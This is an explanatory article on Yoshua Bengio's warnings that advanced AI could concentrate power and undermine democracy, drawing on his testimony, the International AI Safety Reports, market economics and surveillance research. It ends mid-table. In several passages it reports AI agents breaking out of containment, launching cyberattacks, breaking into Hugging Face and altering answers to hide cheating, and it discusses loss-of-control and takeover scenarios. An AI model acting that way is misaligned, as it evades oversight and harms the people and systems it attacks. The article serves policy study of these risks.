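# Yoshua Bengio's warnings that advanced AI could concentrate power and erode democracy

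## Who Bengio is and what he has said about AI and power

Yoshua Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of deep learning, the method behind most current AI, in which large networks of simple computing units learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. He has taught at the Université de Montréal since 1993, founded Mila, Quebec's AI institute, and shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. For most of his career he worked on making AI more capable, and he guessed that superhuman AI, which would surpass people at most intellectual tasks, was 20 to 100 years away. ChatGPT and GPT-4 led him to shorten that estimate to 5 to 20 years, as he wrote in his June 2023 *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*. That spring he signed an open letter asking for a pause in developing more powerful systems, and then a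 one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build advanced AI that people can trust.

Much of what he has said since then is about humans losing control of AI. He has also warned since 2023 that AI could give a few people, companies or states enough power to undermine democracy, even if it works exactly as its owners want.

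### AI that escapes control and AI that obeys

These are different dangers, and fixing one may do nothing about the other. Bengio distinguished them most clearly in his *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), prepared for a US Senate forum. The first problem he described is alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Nobody knows how to do this reliably for advanced AI. If alignment fails in a powerful enough system, the result could be loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it.

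Bengio called the second problem "social and political". He said that even controllable AI is dangerous if its owners use it to gain "economic, political or military dominance". If researchers solved alignment completely, an AI would do what its owner wants, which may include rigging an election. Better alignment would not prevent this and might even make it worse, since a reliable tool is more useful to a would-be autocrat than an erratic one.

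Concentration of power means that a few people, companies or states gain economic, political or military power that others can no longer check. Market concentration is narrower and means that a few companies hold most of a market. It can lead to concentration of power, but a company with 80% of its market may still have to answer to courts, regulators and voters. Checks and balances are arrangements, such as courts, elections and a free press, by which some holders of power restrain others. Bengio worries about AI strong enough to let its owners get around them. He is mostly talking about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems (those that can do many kinds of task) at a given time.

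In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, a 2023 essay for the *Journal of Democracy*, Bengio sorted the harms of AI by whose goals conflict. If someone uses AI to manipulate voters, the system does what its operator wants, and the conflict is between the operator and society. If a system discriminates against women although its operator never wanted that, the conflict is between the operator and the AI. If an AI has acquired a strong goal of preserving itself and people can no longer switch it off, its goals conflict with everyone's. Using AI to dominate others belongs in the first category, because the system is working as its owner intends.

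Bengio's own terms do not fit this scheme neatly. In the same essay, he used "rogue AI" to mean a powerful AI that tries to carry out harmful goals, whether or not a person intended them, so the term covers both a runaway system and a weapon that obeys a dictator. He also wrote of dangerous power concentration "either at the command of a human or not". In the Senate statement, he described concentration of power as a "common risk factor" behind several threats to democracy, because a single very capable AI could wield great power, and so could a single organisation that kept control of it. It is therefore more useful to look at who ends up holding the power than to count how often he says "rogue" or "power".

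### From the 2023 FAQ to the Digitalist Papers

Bengio seems to have worried about who controls AI before he became alarmed about AI escaping human control. In the June 2023 FAQ, he recalled that he had already spoken about the concentration of "expertise, power and capital" in a small and unrepresentative group, mostly men with computer science degrees from the richest countries. He also extended the word "catastrophic" to outcomes in which few people die but human rights and democracy suffer severe damage.

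On 25 July 2023 Bengio testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, alongside Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. What he said about power differs between the texts of his testimony. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), contains the opening statement he delivered aloud, which does not mention concentration of power. He did speak of threats to democracy, but he attributed the severe risks to malicious users and to AI systems whose strategies depart from human values. The question of ownership came from Senator Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, who imagined AI in the hands of two or three corporations and a few governments and called that "the true nightmare".

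In his spoken remarks, Bengio came closest to the subject when answering Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the hearing. He said the United States should develop defences against rogue AI with its allies, because one of the governments doing this work might some day stop being democratic. He did not want such a country to be the only one working on superhuman AI.

In his *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), Bengio listed an "emerging concentration of capacity/power at odds with democracy and market efficiency" among the harms he had long tried to publicise. He named four things that governments can influence: who has access to powerful AI, how well its goals match human ones, how capable it is, and how much it can do in the world. Restricting access to a dangerous system means fewer people can misuse it, but it also gives those few sole use of it. Bengio treated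 it as an open question how to regulate access without concentrating power in "a few unelected individuals and/or large profit-driven companies".

As a partial remedy, Bengio proposed that governments license the organisations allowed to hold the source code and trained models of the most advanced systems. A "substantial fraction" of the licence holders would have to spread the benefits, through public funding or a duty to serve the global public good. He gave no figure for the fraction. Spreading the benefits would not necessarily spread power, since a company can share its profits widely and still decide alone what its AI does. In 2024 he published a revised version of the testimony, *Government Interventions to Avert Future Catastrophic AI Risks*, in the *Harvard Data Science Review*. There he called for strong democratic governance of powerful AI, whether private companies or governments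 hold it.

The *Journal of Democracy* published his essay online in September 2023 and in print in its October issue. The essay contains the most extreme form of his warning, that a few individuals in control of superhuman AI "would accrue a level of power never before seen in human history".

Bengio's other Senate text of 2023, the written statement on the two challenges of alignment and politics, is easy to confuse with his July testimony. It comes from the AI Insight Forum of 6 December 2023, which was not a committee hearing. Senators Chuck Schumer, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young hosted a series of these forums, and the eighth was on the risks of AI. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Schumer's Senate office, lists Bengio among the participants.

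In it Bengio also described a dilemma that he has never fully resolved. If developers release the most capable systems as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, terrorists can use them too. But if one closed system is far ahead of all others, it becomes a single point of failure. An authoritarian government could seize it, someone could leak it by mistake, or its makers could lose control of it, and democracies would have no equally strong system to defend themselves with. He proposed publicly funded labs in several democracies.

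In 2024 he raised these themes with a national-security audience in a paper for the Aspen Strategy Group, a US policy forum. In 2025 he briefed the UN Security Council, and that December he published an essay for the Digitalist Papers, a Stanford series on AI and society. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025), Bengio named three new categories of catastrophic risk: chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AIs.

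### What he said in 2026

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by about 100 experts. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview for the launch of the 2026 edition, he said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", and that developers and outside researchers had since seen early signs of deception and cheating in frontier models.

On 14 June he appeared on *In mezz'ora*, a programme of the Italian broadcaster Rai. Rai put "AI Can Destroy Democracy" in the video's title, but the first danger he named was loss of control, according to the transcript, *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). The second was governments that use AI to "dominate society, undermine democracy, or alter geopolitics", and he asked viewers to imagine Hitler or Stalin with today's AI. The last was individuals such as terrorists. In a separate argument about power between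 states, he told Europe to invest heavily in its own AI and data centres, saying that rules alone cannot protect it from economic and political dominance by other countries.

Bengio's tone was darker by September. OpenAI had disclosed that in July a swarm of its AI agents, programs that act on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In an interview with the news agency AFP, published in The Korea Times as *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he treated such autonomous action as the central threat. He also discussed democracy. In the Rai interview he had blamed owners who abuse AI, but here he warned that the agents themselves, without any such owner, might form a personal connection with people and persuade them to act against the common interest. He ended by hoping for a world closer to "democratic values and values of power sharing".

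A week later, on 23 September, he addressed the Security Council. Executives of three leading AI companies spoke at the same meeting, as BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reported. His address, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, opens with AI agents that broke out of containment, launched cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide their cheating. He then listed three global threats: catastrophic misuse, power concentration and loss of control. He rejected the companies' claim that a race leaves them no choice. He said that a small group in a handful of countries was making the decisions about this technology, and that "decisions that affect us all should be made by us all". One of his three remedies was to move from "concentrated power toward real global dialogue".

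Bengio also asked the Council for a licensing system for frontier AI, like those for medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. In 2023 he had attached a condition to licensing so that it would not concentrate power in a few corporations, but the speech includes no such condition.

At a separate meeting at UN headquarters that month, he spoke only about misaligned goals. *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026) reports him as saying that if capabilities keep growing and alignment remains unsolved, it is "almost certain" that some AIs will be smart enough to get through human defences. On 24 November the American broadcaster CBS ran another interview, headlined *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

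### Has his emphasis moved?

In his July 2023 opening statement, as printed by the Senate Judiciary Committee, Bengio was already more concerned about the future risk of losing control of superhuman AI than about discrimination or disinformation, and he did not mention concentration of power. In his September 2026 speech, he spent more time on uncontrolled agents, but he also named concentration of power as a global threat and returned to it when discussing remedies. These two short addresses to political bodies are a fairer comparison than the 2023 essay and the AFP interview, which could easily suggest that his concern had shifted from power to control. He wrote the essay for a journal about democracy and gave the interview weeks after a much-publicised break-in by AI agents.

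The lists of risks in Bengio's longer texts do not show a move away from concentration of power either. The three main scenarios for major harm in his written testimony were deliberate misuse, unintended harm and loss of control. Concentration of power came up mainly as a side effect of restricting access. By December 2025 it was one of his three catastrophic risks, and it was still on the list at the Security Council nine months later. If anything, it has become more prominent, while loss of control has been prominent throughout.

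The evidence Bengio can point to has clearly changed. In December 2023 he conceded that there is a limit to how confident anyone can be about dangers researchers have not reproduced in a laboratory. By the autumn of 2026 he could open a speech with things AI agents had actually done. He had no single comparable event to cite for concentration of power, which is probably one reason he discusses it less in his recent interviews.

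## Why few companies build the leading systems, according to the International AI Safety Reports

Bengio's warning starts from the economic observation that very few organisations can build frontier AI. The most closely reviewed explanation is in the International AI Safety Reports, which he chairs.

The series began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where the governments present agreed to support a shared review of the science. Seventy-five experts published an interim edition, Bengio and colleagues' *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, in May 2024. The first full edition, Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report*, followed in January 2025 with 96 contributors. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second full edition in February 2026 with more than 100 contributors.

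Governments and international bodies nominate a panel that comments on drafts of the reports. The panel for the 2026 edition had members from 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD, according to the summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* on Bengio's website. AI companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, also review the drafts, which discuss these companies' market position.

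The reports make no policy recommendations. According to their disclaimers, the 2024 and 2025 editions do not represent the views of Bengio, their chair, and the 2026 edition does not "necessarily" represent them. He has ultimate responsibility for the content, but claims that so many experts can agree on may be weaker than those he makes under his own name.

### The cost of a leading model

In 2017, Google researchers trained the first Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with about $930 worth of computing. In 2023, the computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost about $191 million. The 2025 report gives both estimates and puts the full cost of developing a leading model, including data and staff, at up to hundreds of millions of dollars. Training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to the 2026 report. If that continues, the largest training runs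 will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

Economists call such obstacles barriers to entry. Besides money, a developer needs specialised chips. In 2024 a top chip cost about $15,000, and American technology companies were the main buyers, according to the interim report. A company without enough chips can rent computing power through cloud services, but Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 67% of that market. All three also develop AI models, so a newcomer may have to rent from a competitor.

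Much of the best training data belongs to companies that already run large platforms. Websites have also begun to block the programs that AI developers use to copy their pages, which hurts small developers most because large ones can pay for licences. Few people have the skills to train frontier models, and companies compete hard to hire them. Established technology companies had many of these resources before general-purpose AI took off, while a newcomer has to acquire them all before it has sold anything.

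### How a lead can feed itself

High costs explain why few companies enter the market, and the 2025 report uses economies of scale to explain why the leaders should stay ahead. A company pays to train a model once, and each answer then costs little. The report gives estimates of $40 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and a few cents for each query. Spread over 100 million queries, the training cost would be 40 cents per query, but over 10 billion it would be only 0.4 cents. A rival with an equally good model and a hundredth of the customers would have to charge far more to break even.

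Larger models also tend to perform better, so a company that can afford a bigger one attracts more customers. Those customers produce data that the company can use to train its next model. The experts call this a network effect. They wrote that these conditions can lead to a "winner takes all" market, in which one company captures most of the sales even if customers only slightly prefer its product.

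Small rivals often lose their independence. A start-up that cannot afford its own computing power may give a large company access to its innovations in exchange for the use of that company's machines, or sell itself outright. Governments that fund small companies to increase competition can therefore make them more attractive acquisition targets.

The evidence for this account is uneven. The network effect is probably weaker than in social media, which the experts used as an example of a winner-takes-all market. People join a social network because their friends are on it, but a chatbot doesn't give better answers just because a friend uses it too. Extra users improve the answers only if the company learns something useful from their conversations. The experts also reported a consensus that the market for general-purpose AI is highly concentrated, but the only market share in their section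 on the subject is the 67% for cloud computing, which covers all kinds of cloud customers and does not measure AI sales.

The 2025 report also describes the same market as both highly concentrated and fiercely competitive. A few companies can compete hard for a prize that only one of them may win, and the experts worried that they would skimp on safety testing to get there first. The problem in 2025 was therefore a shortage of competitors rather than a monopoly.

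### Who decides, and what fails together

The interim report says that general-purpose AI could centralise decision-making in a few companies more than ever before. The 2025 report makes a narrower claim, that a few companies will probably dominate decisions about developing and deploying AI. Both editions add that a few companies or governments could use AI maliciously for manipulation, persuasion and control, and the 2025 edition also mentions censorship. That single sentence, which cites no study, is the closest these sections come to Bengio's warning about democracy.

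The reports also describe the risk of single points of failure, meaning models on which many sectors depend. Bengio has used the phrase differently, for one lab far ahead of all others. If hospitals, banks and government agencies all build on the same model, a fault in it can reach them all at once. Attackers might disrupt public infrastructure by overloading the service that connects it to a popular model. Several banks using one model might make the same choices at the same moment, which could destabilise a market even if nothing malfunctioned.

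These scenarios are hypothetical. The experts admitted that nobody had an established method for modelling how such a failure would spread, which makes it hard to design safeguards. They also suggested that a company may take more risks once society depends on it, because it expects the government to rescue it as governments have rescued large banks. The evidence that rescues encourage risk-taking is mixed, and the experts knew of no direct studies of how much AI companies invest in safety.

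The two harms may need different remedies. More competitors would spread decisions among more people but might do little to prevent shared failures. According to the 2026 report, separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways and may have the same weaknesses.

### What changed in February 2026

The 2024 and 2025 reports each had a section on market concentration, but the 2026 report does not. Bengio explained in his foreword that the team had narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2025 report covered six systemic risks, including market concentration and the divide between countries that develop AI and those that do not. The 2026 report covers only two, the effects on labour markets and on human autonomy. A footnote gives bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of what the new scope leaves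 out, but does not mention market concentration.

The 2026 edition still covers parts of the subject in other sections. It now lists shared reliance on a few models and training costs among the challenges of managing risk, but the experts' concern about costs is that outsiders cannot afford to check the companies' work. They added that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they offer the public. In the section on jobs, they wrote that AI may shift earnings from workers to owners of capital, such as shareholders in AI companies.

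The report also mentions power in passing. In the section on technical safeguards, it cites some researchers who think that designing AI to balance many people's preferences could distract from "the concentration of wealth and influence". In the section on resilience, it warns that AI which helps governments analyse large streams of data could also enable surveillance and social control. These remarks don't amount to an assessment of concentration of power, though Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, listed it among the report's subjects in his foreword.

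The 2026 edition includes a chart of where notable AI models came from in 2024. It gives the United States 64.5%, China 24.2% and the rest of the world 12.3%, which adds up to 101%, too large an excess for rounding to explain. The last figure is probably a mistake. If 40 of 62 models were American and 15 were Chinese, the first two shares would be right and the remaining 7 models would make up 11.3%. Correcting the figure changes little, because the chart counts models by country, regardless of how many people use them, so it doesn't show any company's market share.

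The experts stopped reviewing market concentration when the scope narrowed, which does not mean they withdrew their earlier findings. As a result, the series' fullest account of the subject rests on evidence published before 5 December 2024.

### What Bengio told the Security Council

On 24 September 2025, Bengio briefed the UN Security Council on three risks he said were "outlined in the report". He began with "market and power concentration", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). He said that AI as capable as humans could give a few firms, states or people a strategic advantage over everyone else, which might lead to a "disproportionate economic, political, or military concentration of power".

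The 2025 report supports only part of this. Its section on market concentration and single points of failure covers the economic side well. The only support for the political side is the sentence about manipulation, censorship and control. The section does not discuss military dominance, and the introduction excludes military uses of narrow AI, such as autonomous weapons, from the report's scope.

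Bengio said only that such an outcome was possible, and he was free to draw his own conclusions. But his listeners could not tell which claims were the experts' findings and which were his opinion. The UN's summary of the meeting, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, lists the concentration of power among the risks in the report. Bengio's wording is much closer to his 2023 Senate statement, which warned of "economic, political or military dominance", than to the report.

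### The UN panel's report

In his 2026 foreword, Bengio wrote that the narrower scope would complement the work of a new UN body, which he co-chairs with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. That body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), released its preliminary report on 1 July. The panel's 40 members, from 37 countries, wrote the report in about a month and a half, and Ressa called it "the minimum we all agree on".

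One of Ressa's three headlines at the launch was that "the power is concentrating", according to the United Nations transcript. She said that the United States accounts for 75% of the computing power in the world's largest AI clusters. The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026) reported that China has roughly 15%. Bengio also raised the concentration of power and predicted that the gap between "the haves and the have-nots" would grow as AI becomes more capable.

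These figures cover countries, whereas the Safety Reports' argument about barriers to entry concerns companies. A country's share of computing power does not show who there decides how to use it. For governments elsewhere, the dependence matters whoever makes those decisions. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the UN talks that followed in Geneva, told Hisae Kawamori in *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* that frontier developers were "basically concentrated in two countries" and that this left other countries with many questions.

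Like the Safety Reports, the panel's report makes no recommendations, although Ressa said that it sets out the tools governments have. In a press release, the United Nations (2026) promised a first comprehensive report in 2027. Bengio helps lead both projects, so the panel is not a fully independent check on the Safety Reports.

### Is the market still closing?

The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that the gap between the leading closed models and the best open-weight ones had narrowed since January 2025. That month, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed about as well as OpenAI's closed model o1 on several standard tests. The report's text estimated the gap at less than a year, though a caption put it at about a year. The narrowing is partial evidence against the idea that rising costs are shutting everyone else out, because competitors should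 then be falling further behind.

So the leaders had not pulled away by the start of 2026, even though their costs had kept rising. The true gap may be larger than public comparisons show, because these leave out the stronger models that companies keep for internal use. It is also unclear whether open-weight models reduce market concentration, which the 2025 report called a key evidence gap. Such models clearly help companies that build applications, since they do not have to pay for training. But the company that releases a popular model can set the industry's standards, absorb outsiders' improvements for free and hire the people who made them.

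The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib dispute a stronger claim, that AI is a natural monopoly, meaning a market that one company can serve at a lower total cost than two or more can, as with water pipes. In the simplest case, a company's total cost is F + cq, where F is the cost of training a model, c is the cost of answering one query and q is the number of queries. Two companies that split the same customers pay F twice between them, so one company could always serve those customers for less. By this formula alone, AI looks like a natural monopoly.

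How much this matters depends on the size of F relative to sales and other costs. Suppose that training costs $1 billion and customers spend $50 billion a year. Five competitors would then duplicate $4 billion of training, or 8% of sales, and customers might gladly pay that to have a choice. The cost of answering each query, c, also matters. In a note at the front of the 2025 report, Bengio pointed out that models become more expensive to run when they use more computing power on each problem. That raises c, which companies of any size must pay on every query. A water company can also use its pipes for decades, while an AI company must pay F again whenever a competitor releases a better model. This keeps the leader from relying on one success, but it also makes it harder for rivals with less money to keep up.

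These are good reasons to doubt that one company will take the whole market, but weaker reasons to doubt the experts' main prediction that a few companies would dominate. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can all compete at the frontier without giving the public any say in what they build. Even a short lead could matter much more if AI began to speed up AI research, which the experts consider plausible before 2030, because the leader could use its better model to widen the gap.

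## How control of advanced AI could undermine democracy

Bengio has described how a company that leads in AI might gain political power. Whoever controls a far more capable AI than anyone else would gain economic, political and military advantages. Surveillance, automated policing, persuasion and weapons could then help them keep those advantages, and eventually courts, voters and rivals could no longer stop them. This account combines points Bengio has made separately, in texts for different audiences, and some have much better support than others.

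### From capability to advantage

In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, a 2024 paper for the Aspen Strategy Group, Bengio wrote that AI systems answer questions and pursue goals. He argued that whoever sets those questions and goals for a superhuman AI would in effect have better scientific, psychological and planning abilities than any other organisation, and could use them to become even stronger. A year later, in TIME's *We're Not Ready for AI's Risks*, he wrote that "intelligence gives power, potentially highly concentrated".

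A lab's advantage could grow quickly. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and the developer can then run many copies of the model at once. Bengio thought a lab could get the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of AI researchers this way. Experts he cited said that if these researchers designed better AI, the step from human-level to superhuman AI might take a few months to a few years. AI already does a growing share of the research at leading labs, though several of those labs are still close in capability.

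In his December 2023 Senate statement, Bengio said that an AI with only human-level abilities could be dangerous if it were cheap and ran at scale. An AI that was very good at persuading people, for example, could destabilise a democracy without knowing any science. Concentration of power, his "common risk factor", fits this example better than his other one, an AI that designs a lethal virus, because a terrorist could cause a disaster with such a virus without concentrating power.

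The Digitalist Papers essay more clearly separates chaos caused by weak actors from concentration of power among strong ones. Restricting access to powerful AI reduces the risk of chaos but can increase the risk of concentrated power. Bengio had already warned in the Aspen paper that governments must deal with these threats together. He wrote that a country racing to build human-level AI before its adversaries could increase both the danger to democracy and the danger of rogue AI.

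How much power an AI gives its owner depends on how far that AI is ahead of its rivals. In the Aspen paper, Bengio claims that power could become extremely concentrated if no opposing power prevents one AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that nobody else can resist. Two companies with equally good AI would not have that advantage over each other, but both might still have it over the public.

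### Countries that depend on two suppliers

A country can also lose power by depending on AI that other countries control. At a 2026 summit in Copenhagen, Bengio said that if things continue at the current rate, economies will in a few years depend on AI as they now depend on oil. Two countries that control it "will basically call the shots", he said, according to CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI power*. He presumably meant the United States and China.

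Dependence on foreign AI is in one way riskier than dependence on foreign oil. Oil importers can draw on reserves and buy from many producers, whereas a company that runs a model in its own data centres can cut off a foreign customer in seconds. But an open-weight model, unlike oil, isn't used up, and it keeps working after its maker stops cooperating. A country with a copy and its own data centres therefore has a reserve of sorts, although the model will become increasingly outdated and replacement chips may have to come from abroad. Customers can also threaten to switch to a competing supplier, so suppliers would have to act together, or make switching very hard, before they could impose their terms.

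Such a country would lose its independence first. It could still hold fair elections, but the government its voters chose could not refuse certain foreign demands.

### How rulers could keep their power

In his *Journal of Democracy* essay, Bengio wrote that governments could use AI to tighten their hold on power by watching people through cameras, monitoring what they say online, and automating policing and weapons. In the Transformer interview, speaking as a researcher and not as chair of the Safety Report, he said the media and the public pay too little attention to the risk that politicians might use AI against their opponents or that companies might use it to preserve a monopoly.

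The evidence is strongest for surveillance, because states already use AI for it. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues, 2025) describes face-recognition networks that cover whole cities, software that removes social media posts in real time, and systems that try to predict crimes.

AI changes surveillance mainly by making it cheaper. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, gives the example of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, which towards the end had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants for a population of 16 million, or roughly one for every 60 inhabitants. An AI agent could follow each citizen's online activity for a fraction of the price, without the doubts a person might have about the work.

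Page, an economist, cites a study of government purchases in China which found that local unrest increased demand for facial recognition. The economist Martin Beraja and his co-authors call the resulting arrangement "AI-tocracy". According to IEEE Spectrum's *China’s AI-Tocracy Quells Protests and Boosts AI Innovation*, the police gain more control over citizens, and the companies that help the police get access to training data, which lets those companies innovate faster. This is good evidence that AI can make an existing autocracy more secure, but much weaker evidence that AI can turn a democracy into an autocracy.

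Such systems also make mistakes. According to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, false alarms create grievances and overwhelm the security services. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 16,000 of East Germany's 16 million people were dissidents and that software judged 99% of people correctly. It would flag 15,840 dissidents and 159,840 other people, or about ten innocent people for every dissident. The Stasi and its informants numbered 280,000 and could probably have investigated all of these roughly 176,000 cases. For a large police state, false alarms may therefore be more of a political obstacle than a practical one, and a ruler who governs by fear may not mind them much.

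A poorer or less organised government would find this harder. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argues more generally that AI's political effects depend on how capable a state's institutions are and how strong its civil society is.

There is less evidence on persuasion. In the Aspen paper, Bengio cited an experiment in which people debated by text without knowing whether their opponent was human. When GPT-4 had personal information about them, it was substantially more persuasive than human opponents. Bengio thought that a little extra training could make models far more persuasive, and that someone could probably do this with an open-weight model. But changing somebody's opinion in a short conversation is easier than changing their vote months later. In a fair campaign, all parties can use the same tools.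 Persuasion would therefore help a ruler most if they had a much better AI than the opposition or controlled the platforms where people talk.

### Why courts, voters and rivals might fail to stop them

In the Aspen paper, Bengio argued that modern democracy developed alongside newspapers and postal systems, at a time when no single person could easily defeat a majority that could communicate and organise. He warned that the first superhuman AI could end that balance. Its owner might use cyberattacks, political influence or military force to stop others from building their own, and might justify this by saying that an opponent would otherwise do so first. He also mentioned a self-coup, in which a leader who came to office legally takes powers the law does not allow.

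Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, cite an argument for why people would lose their hold over a ruler. Economies and states now need people's work and consent, which gives strikes, boycotts and votes their force. If AI can do the work, that force weakens. A president who orders soldiers to close a parliament has to worry that they will refuse, but an automated army might obey. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores a similar outcome, in which human-level AI concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions. He calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome, and also thinks AI could bring unprecedented freedom.

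Secrecy would make resistance even harder, since a court cannot review a system it does not know exists. In *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us*, Bengio and Stix (2025) called the AI that companies develop and use privately a serious threat to society.

This is the least developed part of Bengio's case. He names the means someone might use to seize power but says little about how it would unfold, such as why judges and generals would go along with it. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours has described the process more fully. In Bengio's defence, he was mostly trying to persuade governments to prepare, and detail can make a scenario seem more likely than it is, even though each added detail is one more thing that has to happen. But without some detail, governments can't tell which safeguards would help or what warning signs to look for.

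A seizure of power might also fail to last. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent disempowerment as humanity losing its influence over the long-term future and every realistic way of regaining it. They point out that handing decisions to AI is not enough to show this, because people may still be able to take the decisions back or change the institutions involved. The same objection applies to handing power to a few people. Dictatorships have often fallen, so anyone who predicts a permanent one has to explain why it would last.

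Bengio can reply that his warning about democracy doesn't depend on a dictatorship being permanent, since twenty years of one would be a catastrophe even if it ended. Cheap surveillance and automated police could also plausibly help an AI-backed regime outlast earlier ones, because they weaken both popular revolts and mutinies. Still, they only make a long dictatorship more plausible, and people who share control of the AI could still stage a palace coup.

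### Dictators, democracies and two ways of learning

Bengio also argues that autocracies are likely to handle dangerous AI worse than democracies. In the 2023 essay, he reasoned that dictators are too sure of their own beliefs and care more about keeping power than about protecting people. If he is right, concentration of power would also make loss of control more likely.

Bengio explained the overconfidence with a comparison from machine learning. He likened dictators to maximum-likelihood training, which picks only the interpretation that makes the observed data most probable, and democracies to Bayesian learning, which weighs every plausible interpretation by its probability.

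An illustration shows why this can matter. Suppose that a government is deciding whether to deploy a new AI. It initially thought the AI was equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and the test results are 1.5 times as probable if it is safe. The probability that it is safe is then 0.6. Deploying it gains 1 if it is safe and loses 10 if it isn't, and holding it back gains nothing. A dictator who accepts the likelier view expects a gain of 1 and goes ahead. A government that weighs both possibilities calculates

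0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−10) = −3.4

and holds it back. It would deploy the AI only if the probability of safety were above 10/11, or about 91%.

Real democracies don't always decide like this. If 60% of voters are convinced that the AI is safe and 40% that it isn't, a simple majority vote leads to deployment, the same result as under the dictator. The vote reflects how many people hold each view, but not how much worse one of the two mistakes would be. Hearings, courts, regulators and a free press can bring that difference into the decision, so the comparison fits them better than it fits elections. A dictator could also ask advisers for honest odds, although they may be afraid to give them.

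Elected leaders can also be very sure of themselves. In September 2026, President Donald Trump dismissed warnings about AI risks as "hoaxes", The Korea Times reported. That same week, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said she would invite the largest AI labs to talks on efforts to pace development. Democratic leaders thus held more than one view of the risk, but because American companies dominated the industry, Trump had much more influence over it than von der Leyen did.

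Bengio's point about self-interest instead changes the payoffs. Suppose the dictator would personally lose only 1 if the AI were unsafe, because other people would suffer most of the harm. Deploying it is then worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2 to the dictator, who would go ahead even with perfect Bayesian reasoning. But a company in a democracy can face the same payoffs if it keeps the profits and others bear the damage, which is a problem for Bengio's comparison. He noted in the Aspen paper that private companies were developing all frontier AI with few or no restrictions. In practice, the choice was therefore often between a company's judgement and a dictator's, and voters had little part in it.

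The Aspen paper also makes a better argument for democracy, that totalitarian regimes lack good ways of correcting their mistakes. In a democracy, journalists can expose a bad decision, courts can stop it and voters can replace the people who made it. These checks can work even when the original decision was unwise, but they require enough time to notice the mistake and undo it, which a loss of control over AI might not allow. Bengio's claim is plausible but untested, because he offered no data on how the two kinds of government have handled other dangerous technologies.

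### Could AI strengthen citizens instead?

Lionel Page, who supplied the Stasi example, also describes a future in which AI helps ordinary people. An AI agent could check a politician's claims against the evidence, or against what the same politician said five years ago, for anyone who lacks the time or expertise to do it. Politicians who knew this might make fewer dubious claims. Page expects similar benefits for consumers dealing with companies and for laypeople dealing with experts.

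His examples are real but modest. In an experiment with about 3,000 participants, people who used AI to research political questions became better at telling true information from false, but ordinary internet searches produced comparable gains, so AI added little. In Brazil, activists launched a project in 2016 whose software, Rosie, flags suspicious expense claims by members of parliament and publishes them. This gives citizens a new power over officials, because few people would check thousands of receipts by hand. But someone still has to investigate the claims and punish any wrongdoing, which is hard if the government controls the courts and the press.

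Page's hopeful scenario also depends on AI serving the person who uses it, with companies having little central influence over what it tells people. Bengio worries that a few owners will have a great deal of influence. The two therefore disagree more about who will control AI than about what it can do, and Page also takes the danger of mass surveillance seriously. Even if everyone has a helpful assistant, a government or company with much more computing power and a better model might still gain more from AI than citizens do.

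### What 272 experts think

Researchers have no past case from which to estimate the chance that AI will concentrate power, so they have asked experts. In June 2026, Saeri and colleagues published the results of a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. It had 272 participants from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds.

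The participants assessed 24 risks over the next five years, each rating only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations would carry on as before, and once assuming that these would take practical, cost-effective precautions.

| Measure | Power centralisation |
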